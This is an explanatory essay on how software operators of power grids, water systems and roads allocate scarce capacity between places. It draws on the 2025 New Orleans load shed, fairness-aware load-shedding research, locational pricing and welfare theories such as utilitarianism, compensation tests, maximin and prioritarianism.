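# Whose welfare an AI operator of power, water or roads should serve when places compete

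## How software comes to choose between places

Power grids, water systems and road networks have limited capacity. They can usually serve everyone, but when demand exceeds capacity, the *operator* (the person, organisation or software that decides from moment to moment how to use that capacity) has to leave somebody short. Because a network covers land, the shortage usually falls on everyone in a particular place. Philosophers and economists have argued for centuries about when one group's gain justifies another group's loss. Control engineers have had to settle the matter in practice, often under another name, because a controller needs an instruction for handling shortages. Engineers increasingly put that instruction in software, some of which they build with machine learning. The old argument is therefore also a practical question about whose welfare the software should serve and how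 it should weigh one district against another.

### Three decisions

On 25 May 2025, southeast Louisiana ran short of electricity although there was plenty elsewhere. One of the four major lines into the area had been out since a tornado in March, and twelve generating units in the region were off. MISO, which coordinates the grid across much of the central United States, concluded that losing one more line could set off a chain of blackouts. Reliability standards give operators 30 minutes to clear such a condition, according to MISO's account to the state regulator, *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025). MISO therefore ordered the local utilities to cut customers off, and about 100,000 lost power. In Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025), a MISO executive compared the lines to bridges onto an island, where closing one limits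 how much traffic can cross.

Entergy, the utility that did most of the cutting, had a procedure for choosing whom to cut. Each year it classifies its feeders, the local lines that run from a substation to homes and businesses, by how much public safety depends on the customers along them. A "rotation load shed tool" then switches off the least critical feeders first and moves the outage around. That afternoon the procedure broke down. According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), MISO had asked for 500 megawatts of cuts, and six minutes of switching off feeders had produced 75. Staff stopped and began opening breakers on the high-voltage transmission system, which blacks out much larger blocks of customers at once. Their criteria for choosing breakers were how much relief each would give the overloaded line, how many megawatts it would shed, and whether opening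 it would make the problem worse somewhere else, none of which took account of who would lose power.

Operating a dam involves the same sort of choice, made more slowly. Manitoba's guideline is to hold the reservoir behind the Shellmouth Dam at 1,386 feet above sea level ahead of the spring thaw. *Dam operations blasted from both sides* (McDowell, 2026) describes a downstream farmer, Stan Cochrane, who still had about 500 wet acres in June after releases from the reservoir raised the Assiniboine River. Cochrane wanted the province to draw the reservoir down further before the melt to make room for the runoff. A second farmer and a campground owner were also unhappy with the dam's management. A lower reservoir protects the fields in a year of heavy snow but leaves less water for people who use the lake in a dry year, and the operator has to set the level before knowing which kind of year it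 will be.

A traffic signal chooses between streets every minute or two, with small stakes each time. Suppose a red light would hold up 20 cars on an avenue or 2 on a side street. Each second of red then adds 20 car-seconds of delay on the avenue or 2 on the side street. A controller that minimizes total delay keeps the side street waiting until its queue has grown, or the avenue has emptied, enough that switching the light would reduce the total, which can take a while if the side street is quiet.

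### Objectives, constraints and the price of a bottleneck

A controller's *objective* is the quantity that engineers build it to make as large or as small as possible, such as total delay for the signal above. A *constraint* is a limit that the controller may not break whatever it would gain by doing so, such as a rule that no approach waits more than two minutes. That rule caps the wait for the driver on the side street however many cars are on the avenue, whereas under the objective alone, enough cars could always justify a longer wait.

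A line, pipe or road is *congested* when it cannot carry everything users want to send through it. Congestion makes places compete. If the grid had not been congested, New Orleans could have drawn on distant power stations, and nobody would have had to choose which neighbourhood to cut off.

A constraint is binding when it is holding the result back, and its *shadow price* is how much the objective would improve if the constraint were one unit looser. Suppose the objective is to cut off as few megawatts as possible, and each megawatt cut in the best available spot takes half a megawatt off the overloaded line. If the line could carry one megawatt more, the operator could leave two more megawatts of customers connected, so the line's shadow price is 2. The shadow price also depends on the objective, so someone who counts hospitals saved instead of megawatts saved will get a different figure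 for the same line under the same conditions.

*Load shedding*, which happened in New Orleans, means deliberately cutting off some customers' power to keep the rest of the grid running. *Curtailment* means ordering a generator, such as a rooftop solar system, to produce less than it could. It also affects some places more than others. On a sunny afternoon the voltage along a street's line tends to rise most at the far end, so a rule that cuts output from whichever panels push the voltage over the limit will tend to affect the same households each time. There are many proposals for sharing out these cuts, but *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review of this work, found no common definition of fairness across studies and no systematic reason for picking one measure over another.

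### How a technical objective ranks places

The objective "minimize unserved energy" ranks places by how much of the scarce capacity they take up. It looks neutral because the formula contains no place names and counts a megawatt-hour the same wherever the customer lives.

In New Orleans, Entergy's engineers aimed to cut as little load as they could, which means cutting where each megawatt gives the overloaded line the most relief. A neighbourhood whose demand adds heavily to the load on that line loses power early, through no fault of its residents, because of the breaker that serves it.

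Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, isolated the effect in a simulation. They took a standard test grid with 14 buses (a bus is a connection point, here standing in for a district), doubled the demand, and removed the largest generator. That left 440 megawatts of generating capacity for 518 megawatts of demand, so the grid had to shed at least 78. The penalty for shedding was $500,000 per megawatt-hour at every bus, so the objective valued everyone's power equally. The cheapest plan still put most of the shedding on three buses, and Bus 14, a small one with a demand of about 30 megawatts, lost almost all its power. Bus 3 lost more megawatts but a much smaller share, since it had over six times the demand. Fang and colleagues attribute this pattern to network limits and to electricity lost in transmission, because a plan that reduces those losses tends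 to drop remote customers before near ones. Adding a strict limit on how much the share of demand lost could differ between buses spread the shedding over most of them and raised the total by about one megawatt.

Scheduling repair crews can produce the same pattern, even when no one sheds load on purpose. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, simulated the 24 hours after a disaster on a 33-bus test network with several broken lines and a limited number of crews. The plan with the lowest total restoration cost left one area, which had low demand and no generators of its own, without power for 17 hours. A plan that put the worst-served buses first reduced this to 10 hours but caused deeper cuts elsewhere in the evening. Sharing power more fairly after reconnection could not have made up the difference, because the area could not receive any power until a crew had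 repaired the line.

Both networks are small, and Fang and colleagues deliberately put theirs under stress, so their numbers will not carry over to a real city. The mechanism probably will, because it requires only a shortage and places that cost different amounts to serve. It also isn't a bug in the usual sense. An engineer can fairly reply that a plan that cuts less power in total leaves more people with power. That is a serious argument, but it rests on a judgment about whose losses count and how to add them up, which physics doesn't settle.

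### The two-district example

In a simple example, two districts, Near and Far, share a network with 60 units of capacity. Delivering one unit uses 1 unit of capacity if it goes to Near and 2 if it goes to Far. Demand in each district is 40 units. Serving both in full would take 40 + 80 = 120 units of capacity, twice what the network has.

If *n* is what Near receives and *f* is what Far receives, the possible outcomes are all the pairs that satisfy

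*n* + 2*f* ≤ 60, with *n* and *f* each between 0 and 40.

On a graph these pairs fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (40, 0), (40, 10) and (0, 30). Most points inside it waste capacity, in that the operator could give one district more without taking anything from the other. The points worth arguing about lie on the sloping edge from (40, 10) to (0, 30). Some of them are:

| Near receives | Far receives | Capacity used for Near | Capacity used for Far |
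|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |

Along this edge, Near loses two units for every unit Far gains. Near can receive its full 40 with some left over, while Far can receive at most 30, even if Near gets nothing.

The units could be megawatts sent over a weak line, water pumped through a leaky main, or cars passing through a junction where one approach needs twice as much green time per car. The setup leaves out who lives in each district, how badly they need what they ask for, whether Far was there first, and who paid for the network. The best row of the table depends on whose welfare counts, and much of the disagreement about that is over which of these missing facts an operator should look up before choosing.

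### What AI does in these systems in 2026

In September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list their uses of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the order defines an AI system as one that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". These three terms can serve as a rough scale of how independently the software acts.

Most documented uses are for prediction. Utilities forecast demand and weather with machine learning, predict outages, and sort through drone images for trees growing near lines. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that AI supports demand forecasts and the ranking of maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable outputs have held back wider deployment. Although a forecast doesn't switch anything off, it can move a shortage from one place to another,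 since an operator who expects too little demand in a district will set aside too little capacity for it. A maintenance ranking also affects places differently, because it determines which of them wait another year for work on an old transformer.

At the next stage, software recommends actions. It has long proposed schedules for *dispatch*, the choice of which power stations run and how much each generates, and AI now improves those schedules. Two US power companies, NextEra and Santee Cooper, described savings of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting (Larson, 2026, *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*). The US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools that would support grid operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). On roads, Google's Project Green Light suggests new signal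 timings to city engineers, who decide whether to use them.

Fully automatic action is older than any of this, and most of it involves no machine learning. When too little generation lowers a grid's frequency, local relays cut a fixed proportion of load within moments, without human involvement. Adaptive traffic systems such as Britain's SCOOT and Sydney's SCATS have retimed signals from detector readings for decades. In South Bend, Indiana, software has opened and closed sewer valves during storms for more than ten years, holding water back in pipes that have room. Zhou and Zhu (2024) point out in *Machine Learning for Scalable and Optimal Load Shedding Under Power System Contingency* that when grid relays cut a fixed local proportion, they take no account of conditions elsewhere, such as one badly congested line. A central optimization does, but it needs data from the whole network and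 time to compute, and a cascade of failures can start within seconds.

Machine learning offers a way round this, and researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) and its university partners have tried using it to decide where to cut power. *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding* (Zhou, Severino and colleagues, 2024) first sets out the full problem, which is to minimise the cost of generation plus a very large penalty on total load shed. The constraints include the usual line and generator limits and several fairness rules. No bus may lose more than 40 percent of its load or too much more than the average, no two buses may differ by more than a set amount, and the cuts may not track local features such as disability or minority status too closely. An ordinary solver needed about six seconds on a model grid of 73 buses.

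The shortcut works because only some constraints bind at the best solution. Once those are known, the rest can be dropped, leaving a set of linear equations. Zhou and colleagues solved 2,500 cases in advance and found only seven patterns of binding constraints. They trained a neural network to predict the pattern from the loads, and it was right 99.46 percent of the time on the constraints that switch between binding and not binding. Solving the equations then took 0.3 milliseconds, about 20,000 times faster than before. The test was easy, because the load varied at only two buses. A missed constraint also matters more than the percentage suggests, because the resulting plan may break that limit.

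Zhou and Zhu went further and removed the control room. In their design, each load centre has its own neural network, which uses only local measurements to predict the local shadow price of power, so the centres don't need to communicate. A short formula then converts that price into an amount of load to cut. The formula also includes a cost of shedding, which can differ from bus to bus according to the priority of the customers there. This cost acts as a *welfare weight*, the figure by which one place's gain or loss is multiplied before everything is added up, and a person has to set it.

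So far this has been done only in simulation, and the speed would help only in some emergencies. Six seconds would have been ample in New Orleans, where the operators had half an hour. Entergy blames the failure of its ranking on short notice and a vague order that named two areas but no particular equipment. Milliseconds matter in faster collapses, when people cannot take part in the decision and the system follows whatever its designers wrote beforehand.

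### From case-by-case choices to a standing rule

In New Orleans, both ways of deciding were used within a few minutes. The feeder classification was a rule that the utility had set in advance and could have shown to anyone who asked. Experts used their judgement to choose the breakers under a deadline, and the public explanation came almost three months later, in a report dated August.

Automation moves decisions from the second kind to the first. A traffic signal with a 90-second cycle divides up green time 960 times a day, or about 350,000 times a year, by rules its designers set once. A dispatcher who cut Far on Monday might remember that on Thursday and cut Near instead. A controller does that only if someone has included past cuts in its inputs. Otherwise it cuts the same district whenever the same conditions recur.

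People can at least write the software's rule down, argue about it and change it before the next shortage. Zhou and colleagues' 40 percent ceiling, for example, is a line in a formula, and a city council could ask for 30 percent instead. How well this works in practice depends on how the utility builds and records its system. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. Axios reported that after the May outage Davante Lewis, a Louisiana utility commissioner, said at a New Orleans council meeting that utilities had favoured industrial customers at the expense of homes and smaller businesses. Such a charge is very hard to prove or refute when operators choose breaker by breaker in a hurry, but someone could check it if there were a written rule and a record of what went into it.

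## Maximize total benefit and compensate the losers

Anyone writing such a rule needs an *aggregation rule*, a way to turn the gains and losses of many people or places into one ranking of outcomes. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) describes the plain sum of everyone's costs as the most popular approach in systems that share out things like power, water or road space. Part of its appeal is that it is easy to compute, but there is also a moral case for it.

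In the two-district example, moving from 40 units for Near and 10 for Far to equal shares of 20 takes 20 units from Near to give Far 10 more, and the other 10 reach nobody. People who prefer the larger total count a unit the same whoever gets it, so they don't see themselves as favouring Near. Counting this way also rules out exceptions for a large factory or a well-connected suburb. If the result seems unfair to Far, they would send Far money. Unlike a unit of power, a dollar costs about the same to send anywhere, and people in Far can spend it on whatever they need most.

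### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Utilitarians since Bentham had wanted to maximize the sum of well-being, but for a long time they took for granted that adding was the right way to combine people's interests. The economist John Harsanyi argued for it from premises about risk in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents the proof with very little mathematics, in a version that is easy to adapt to a power cut.

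Suppose one resident of Near and one of Far both want power tonight, and a coin toss could decide who gets it in two ways. In the first, both get power on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only the Near resident gets power on heads and only the Far resident does on tails. Each person has a 50 percent chance either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other.

Harsanyi's first premise is that if two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall. His second is that the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Write *V* for overall value and set *V*(neither) at 0. Since the two tosses are equally good,

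½ *V*(both) = ½ *V*(Near only) + ½ *V*(Far only).

Doubling both sides gives *V*(both) = *V*(Near only) + *V*(Far only), so the value of supplying both people is the sum of the values of supplying each. Partial supply can be valued too. If the Near resident thinks two hours of power is as good as a 60 percent chance of power all evening, then two hours has a value of 0.6 × *V*(Near only).

The first premise is the most open to attack. Someone who cares about equality may think the second toss is worse, because it always leaves one person in the dark while the other has light. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the premise for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. But if the second toss came with a small bonus for both residents, both would prefer it, and an egalitarian who holds this view might still have to overrule them.

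The proof also leaves open the welfare weights, meaning how much *V*(Near only) should count relative to *V*(Far only). Harsanyi had a second argument, which concluded that a person with an equal chance of being anyone affected would choose the highest average welfare. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that he thought this justified equal weights without any further ethical premise. Suppose each district has 40 homes that want one unit each. Someone who will live in one of the 80 homes, without knowing which, has a 62.5 percent chance of power if Near gets 40 units and Far gets 10, and a 50 percent chance under equal shares.

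Karni and Weymark instead fix the weights by adding an impartiality axiom, which leads to a scale where each person's best outcome counts as 1 and worst as 0. This could give awkward results on a power grid. If the only options are tonight's outage plans, one person's loss of a television and another's loss of a ventilator would both count as a fall from 1 to 0.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's "utility" is a number derived from attitudes to risk and need not be the same as well-being. If utility rises more slowly as a person becomes better off, adding up utilities gives extra weight to people who have less. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the point and use the square root as an example. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have more total utility than one with 10 and one with none. But a square root isn't enough to change the answer in the two-district example. If each district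 is treated as one party whose well-being equals the units it gets, √40 + √10 is about 9.5, while √20 + √20 is about 8.9. Supply would move towards Far only if the curve bent more sharply.

An operator who adds up gains has to compare how much each district would gain from the next unit, but can ignore which district is worse off overall. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone deciding which friend should have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. The giver asks who would enjoy the concert most, not who is already happiest. Shilov and colleagues draw on results in social choice theory to show that if a planner can compare gains but not overall levels, and accepts two modest conditions, the rule has to be a weighted sum. The conditions are that an option better for everyone ranks higher, and that the ranking of two options depends only on how people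 fare under those two. Treating people as interchangeable then makes the weights equal.

Problems arise when planners add up costs that aren't really comparable. The results Shilov and colleagues mention include very long waits for ride-hailing in remote areas and worse energy poverty.

### The compensation test

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and other economists denied that anyone could scientifically compare one person's gain with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires choosing weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any one set, including equal weights.

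Nicholas Kaldor had recently proposed a way round this. His example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. Kaldor argued that an economist who favoured repeal only had to show that everyone else would still be better off after paying the landlords in full for their losses. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes him as saying that whether to pay them was "a political question". Hicks adopted the same standard. Under this *compensation test*, a change is an improvement if the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain, whether or not they pay.

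Suppose each unit of power is worth $1 to whoever gets it. If the split changes from 20 units each to 40 for Near and 10 for Far, Near gains $20 and Far loses $10. Near could give Far $10 and still be $10 ahead, so the change passes the test. The reverse change fails, because Far would gain only $10 and could not make up Near's loss of $20. The test appealed to economists who had given up on comparing people's satisfactions, because it doesn't require deciding whether a dollar matters more in Near or in Far.

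Hicks also had a practical worry that economists who judged each measure by who won and who lost would reject useful reforms, or endorse efficiency in name only. He wanted to work out first whether a change increased the total available, and to treat how to divide it as a separate problem.

### Where locational prices come from

The optimization that finds the largest total benefit for a grid also yields a price for each place, so the operator doesn't have to apply the compensation test to each decision by hand. Hogan (2025), an energy policy professor at Harvard, credits *Spot Pricing of Electricity*, a 1988 book by Fred Schweppe and colleagues, with the idea of using prices to direct dispatch.

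The operator uses what buyers would pay at each place and what generators would charge to look for the schedule with the greatest benefit, which is the value to buyers minus the cost of generation. Generation must equal consumption plus the electricity lost as heat in the wires, and no line may carry more than its limit. If demand is fixed, the schedule with the greatest benefit is also the one with the lowest cost. NYISO (2026), which runs New York's grid, feeds bids, offers and constraints into an optimization that minimizes total production cost and produces both schedules and prices.

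Now suppose a buyer at place *i* wants one more unit. In the best schedule, the last unit consumed there is worth exactly what it costs to supply. If another unit were worth more than its cost, serving it would raise the total, and if the last one were worth less, dropping it would. The cost of serving one more unit at a place is its *locational price*:

*pᵢ* = *λ* + *λℓᵢ* + Σ*ₖ* *μₖsᵢₖ*

The first term, *λ*, is the cost of producing one more unit at a reference point. In the second, *ℓᵢ* is the extra electricity lost on the way for each unit delivered to *i*, so *λℓᵢ* is the cost of replacing it. In the third, *μₖ* is the shadow price of line *k* and *sᵢₖ* is the extra flow that one more unit at *i* puts on that line. Summing *μₖsᵢₖ* over all lines gives the cost of congestion. In the operator's guide, NYISO's *Locational Based Marginal Pricing*, the price has the same three parts: energy,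 losses and congestion.

A line with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero and adds nothing to the congestion term. When a line reaches its limit, the operator has to avoid overloading it by running costlier plants in place of cheaper ones, according to *How Do Electricity Prices Reflect Transmission Congestion?* by the market monitor Potomac Economics. Customers whose demand adds to the flow on that line pay for the switch through the congestion term. The term can be negative where extra demand reduces the flow on the full line.

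Suppose a plant in the hills can generate for $30 a megawatt-hour, and the line from there to a city is full. The next megawatt-hour for the city must come from a local plant that charges $90. Ignoring transmission losses, the price is $30 in the hills and $90 in the city, and the line's shadow price is the difference, $60. The operator buys at $30, sells at $90 and collects $60 in *congestion revenue* on every megawatt-hour that crosses the line. Under the market design that Hogan recommends, a generator and a customer who arrange their own sale across the line pay the same $60 a megawatt-hour to use it.

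New England's operator calculates such prices at more than 1,000 points, and a public graph shows their three components (ISO Newswire, *Hourly LMP Graph tracks wholesale prices*, 2025). The operator uses the prices to collect congestion charges and to calculate payments to holders of financial transmission rights, which are contracts that pay according to the price difference between two places (ISO New England training course, 2024).

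### The two districts with prices

In the two-district example, assume that each unit delivered is worth 1 to whoever receives it and costs nothing to produce. A unit of capacity creates a benefit of 1 if used for Near and 0.5 if used for Far, because Far needs two units of capacity for each unit delivered. The operator therefore serves Near first, delivering 40 units, and uses the remaining 20 units of capacity to deliver 10 to Far. The total benefit is 50, the most the network can produce.

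If capacity were 61 units instead of 60, the extra unit would go to Far, because Near's demand is already met, and would deliver half a unit there. The shadow price of capacity is therefore 0.5, so a delivered unit uses capacity worth 0.5 in Near and 1 in Far.

Near pays 20 for power worth 40, which leaves it a surplus of 20. Far pays 10 for power worth 10 and keeps no surplus at all. The operator collects 30, the same as 60 units of capacity at 0.5 each. What happens to that 30 makes all the difference to Far:

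| Arrangement | Units to Near | Units to Far | Near's net benefit | Far's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, free | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Priced, operator keeps the 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Priced, 10 back to Near and 20 to Far | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Priced, 5 back to Near and 25 to Far | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |

In the third row, Near is better off than under equal shares and Far is no worse off. In the fourth, both are better off and end up equal, so even a strict egalitarian should prefer it to sharing the power equally, if they think money can make up for missing power.

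Each district would get the same refund if it owned rights to the capacity it would use under equal shares and the operator paid owners the shadow price of 0.5 per unit. Far would receive 20 for its 40 units, and Near would receive 10 for its 20. Hogan (1992), in *Contract Networks for Electric Power Transmission*, worked out a way to assign long-term capacity rights on real grids, where power spreads over many lines and nobody can say which path a given sale took.

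The operator has to pay the refund as a lump sum that doesn't depend on how much anyone uses. If Far's residents received their 20 as a discount of 2 on each of their 10 units, the price they paid for power would fall below zero, and they would ask for much more than the network could deliver. Keeping the full price also gives people a reason to fix the shortage. Someone installing a battery or a small generator would earn 1 a unit in Far and 0.5 in Near, whereas free and equal supply would give them no reason to choose Far.

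### When nobody pays

In the second row of the table, the operator keeps the 30 or pays it to investors who own the transmission rights, so Far ends up with nothing and Near is no better off than under equal shares. The change still passes the compensation test because the money to pay Far exists.

This complaint is older than the test, since Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1894 that compensation should count in economic policy only if someone carries it out (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou 1999). Hicks wrote that past reforms had usually gone ahead without payment and left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He would not say that losers should always receive compensation, because he thought that depended on values economists had no special authority over. But he wanted economists to consider every reform together with some way of compensating the losers, and to count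 the cost of that compensation. He expected some reforms with small gains to fail as a result.

Defenders of network pricing have a better reply than most reformers, because running the system already brings in congestion revenue, so compensating Far doesn't require a new tax. That reply doesn't cover emergencies. Switching off a feeder raises no money, and a utility that wants to pay the people on it has to set up the scheme beforehand. The compensation test is a good way to find out whether a deal could leave everyone better off. But until someone commits to that deal, Far has good reason to refuse, and much of the resistance to actual pricing reforms comes from places in Far's position.

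The test also has a logical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass the test and, once it is made, reversing it can pass too. Feldman explains that this can happen when a change produces more of one good and less of another. Adding up gains in money leads to a similar contradiction when relative prices shift, but not if there is only one good or relative prices stay the same. The two-district example has only one good, so the problem doesn't arise there. A real switch to locational pricing changes relative prices on purpose, so the problem could arise in principle, although it probably matters little for households that spend a small part of their income on electricity.

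### Power that money cannot replace

Suppose one of Far's 40 homes has a ventilator and no battery, so a unit of power there is worth 100 instead of 1. A utilitarian would say that the sum was always meant to count this home's greater need. If the operator can supply the home separately, the best plan still gives 40 units to Near and 10 to Far, with the ventilator supplied first, and the total benefit is 149.

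If the operator can't single out the home with the ventilator and gives Far's 10 units to homes at random, the ventilator has a one-in-four chance of getting power, and the expected total drops to about 75. Sending all the capacity to Far would raise the expected total to about 104, even though Near would get nothing and the ventilator would still have a one-in-four chance of losing power. The right plan therefore depends on what the operator knows and can switch. In New Orleans, the operator could switch only whole blocks of customers.

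Paying afterwards doesn't solve this. Hicks measured a loss by the compensation that would keep a person as satisfied as before, and no such sum exists for someone who dies when their ventilator stops. A power cut that was certain to kill would therefore fail the compensation test, however many other people gained. Money can still help if it comes early enough to buy a backup battery. Where that isn't possible, the operator can require that the home stay connected and maximize total benefit within that constraint. Most utilitarians would accept this as a practical rule, because in an emergency it is safer than relying on someone to have entered the right value for each home.

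### When richer districts bid more

Willingness to pay depends on income as well as need. Suppose people in both districts need power equally, but Far is richer, so its residents would pay 3 per delivered unit while Near's would pay 1. A unit of capacity is then worth 1.5 in Far and 1 in Near, so an operator that maximizes willingness to pay sends everything to Far. Far gets 30 units and Near gets none. Deliveries fall from 50 units to 30, but measured benefit rises from 70 to 90. The operator favors Far whenever its residents would pay more than twice as much as Near's.

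University of Utah economists Glick and Lozada argue that every economic definition of an efficiency improvement favours wealthy people or firms, often because the definition depends on who already owns what. Hicks made a related criticism, pointing out that his predecessors Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou had ignored differences in what money is worth to rich and poor, although their own principles seemed to require them to consider those differences.

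The usual reply is to deal with income through taxes and benefits, not through how the network is run. This has some force, because a rule that favours poor districts also helps the rich households in them and misses poor households elsewhere. But it works only if the taxes and benefits exist. An operator that can't count on them could correct for income with welfare weights. Multiplying Far's willingness to pay by one third restores the original plan of 40 and 10, though somebody has to choose and defend that weight.

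The operator could also set a single value per unit of electricity for everyone, as Fang and colleagues did in their simulation. That takes income out of the calculation, but it values a unit that powers a ventilator the same as one that powers a swimming pool pump.

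## Give more to the places that get least

An obvious way to help Far is to raise its welfare weight, but in the two-district example that never gets the districts to share. Suppose the operator counts each unit in Near once and each unit in Far *w* times. Along the sloping edge *n* = 60 − 2*f*, so the weighted total is

*n* + *wf* = 60 + (*w* − 2)*f*.

If *w* is below 2, each extra unit for Far lowers the total, so the result stays at 40 for Near and 10 for Far. Above 2, each one raises the total, and the result jumps to 0 for Near and 30 for Far. At exactly 2, all the splits along the edge tie. Because the weight is fixed, Far's thirtieth unit counts as much as its first, so a weight high enough to move one unit to Far is high enough to move all of them.

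To land somewhere in between, the operator needs a rule that takes account of how much each district already has. Three such rules have serious arguments behind them, and the table sets them beside the largest total:

| Rule | How it chooses | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total | Largest sum | 40 | 10 |
| Proportional fairness | Largest product | 30 | 15 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of what each could have had | 24 | 18 |
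| Maximin | Best result for whoever gets least | 20 | 20 |

### Maximin and leximin

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the outcome that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. If *uᵢ* is what party *i* receives, the operator maximizes min(*u*₁, …, *u_N*). On the sloping edge, Far gets less than Near until both have 20, and past that point Near gets less, so maximin gives each of them 20.

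The best-known argument for this approach comes from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, Rawls imagined people choosing rules without knowing who they would turn out to be, but he thought they would have no basis for Harsanyi's assumption that every position is equally likely. He also thought that some positions would be intolerable, while gains above a decent minimum would matter much less, so people would choose as if they were going to end up in the worst one. They would also have to live with the result, and it is a lot to ask people at the bottom to accept less so that people above them can have more.

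This principle suits life-threatening power cuts much better than slightly longer red lights. Rawls also meant it for a society's basic institutions, and applying it to one evening's electricity needs further argument, since the district that gets the least power tonight may be the richest in town.

*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide to social choice theory for control engineers, gives a more formal route to maximin for an operator who can tell who is worse off but not by how much. The key condition is that a change never makes things worse overall if it helps someone who is worse off at the expense of someone who is better off, leaves the second person still ahead, and affects nobody else. Every step from 40 and 10 towards 20 and 20 is such a change.

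Critics object that the condition puts no limit on how much the better-off person can lose. Suppose Far needed 10 units of capacity for each unit delivered, instead of 2. Maximin would give each district about 5.5 units, although the network could supply 40 to Near and 2 to Far. Near would give up more than 34 units so that Far could gain about 3.5. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) describes it as a drawback of maximin that guaranteeing one party a certain level can take a great deal from the others, even if that party could not have gained much on its own. A defender could reply that Far's extra 3.5 units might keep a clinic open, but then the operator would have a reason to serve the clinic first under almost any rule.

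Maximin also ignores everyone except the worst-off. In the disaster that Mao and colleagues simulated, one area could not receive any power until a crew repaired its line. Until then, the lowest supply was zero whatever the operator did elsewhere, so maximin would rank powering the rest of the network no higher than leaving it all dark. *Leximin* fixes this by comparing the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. For a real network, leximin is probably a better choice than maximin.

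### Why minimizing inequality is a mistake

Maximin leads to equal shares in the example, but it doesn't always require equality. Suppose Far's line is damaged and can deliver only 5 units. Leximin gives Far its 5 and Near its full 40. An operator that minimized inequality would cut Near to 5 as well, without helping anyone in Far.

Engineers often measure inequality with the Gini index or Jain's index. For *N* parties with average *ū*, these are

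*G* = Σ*ᵢ*Σ*ⱼ* |*uᵢ* − *uⱼ*| / (2*N*²*ū*)  and  *J* = (Σ*ᵢuᵢ*)² / (*N* Σ*ᵢuᵢ*²).

Perfect equality gives a Gini index of 0 and a Jain index of 1. When one of *N* parties has everything, the Jain index falls to 1/*N*. Both indices depend only on relative shares, so giving each district 1 unit scores the same as giving each 20.

Hall and colleagues show the consequence with two people. One decision gives them burdens of 1 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 3. Both people would choose the first, but a controller built to optimize either the Gini or the Jain index would pick the second, which has a perfect Gini index of 0 and Jain index of 1, compared with 1/6 and 0.9 for the first. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, give a milder case in which two people could receive 2 and 1 but the Gini index favours 1 and 1, so one person loses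 and nobody gains. They point out that minimizing the variance can go wrong in the same way, and that on a solar grid this could curtail everyone unnecessarily.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. An egalitarian can answer that equality is one good among several, and that the benefits lost usually matter more. That is reasonable, but it means including those benefits in the objective too. One formula that Hall and colleagues allow multiplies the average cost by 1 + *γG*, where *γ* lies between 0 and 1. Even with *γ* at 1, a decision with costs of 1 and 2 scores 1.75 and one with costs of 3 and 3 scores 3, so the controller picks the first.

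Another option is to minimize the total loss but require a certain level of equality. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024) tested this in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, using a 14-bus test grid with 11 customers and 9,765 scenarios that each knocked out five lines. The operator had to minimize load shedding while keeping the Jain index of the cuts, a measure of their equality, above a set minimum. A minimum of about 0.42 was achievable in every scenario. A minimum of about 0.87 was impossible in 1,715 of them, and perfectly equal cuts were impossible in 9,131. A controller with a strict equality constraint would therefore often have no permitted plan during an emergency.

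### Priority for the worse off

Parfit suggested instead that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, a view philosophers now usually call *prioritarianism*. An extra unit for Far counts for a lot because Far has little, and it would count for just as much if Near didn't exist. A prioritarian therefore has no reason to take power from Near when Far can't use it. Unlike maximin, prioritarianism allows a large enough gain to a better-off district to outweigh a small gain to a worse-off one.

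The operator adds up *g*(*uᵢ*), where *g* is a curve that rises more slowly as *uᵢ* grows, such as the square root that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk used. In their example, the square root turned well-being into utility, whereas a prioritarian would apply it because extra well-being matters less morally the more of it a person has. The arithmetic is the same, so people who disagree about the philosophy can still agree on a controller.

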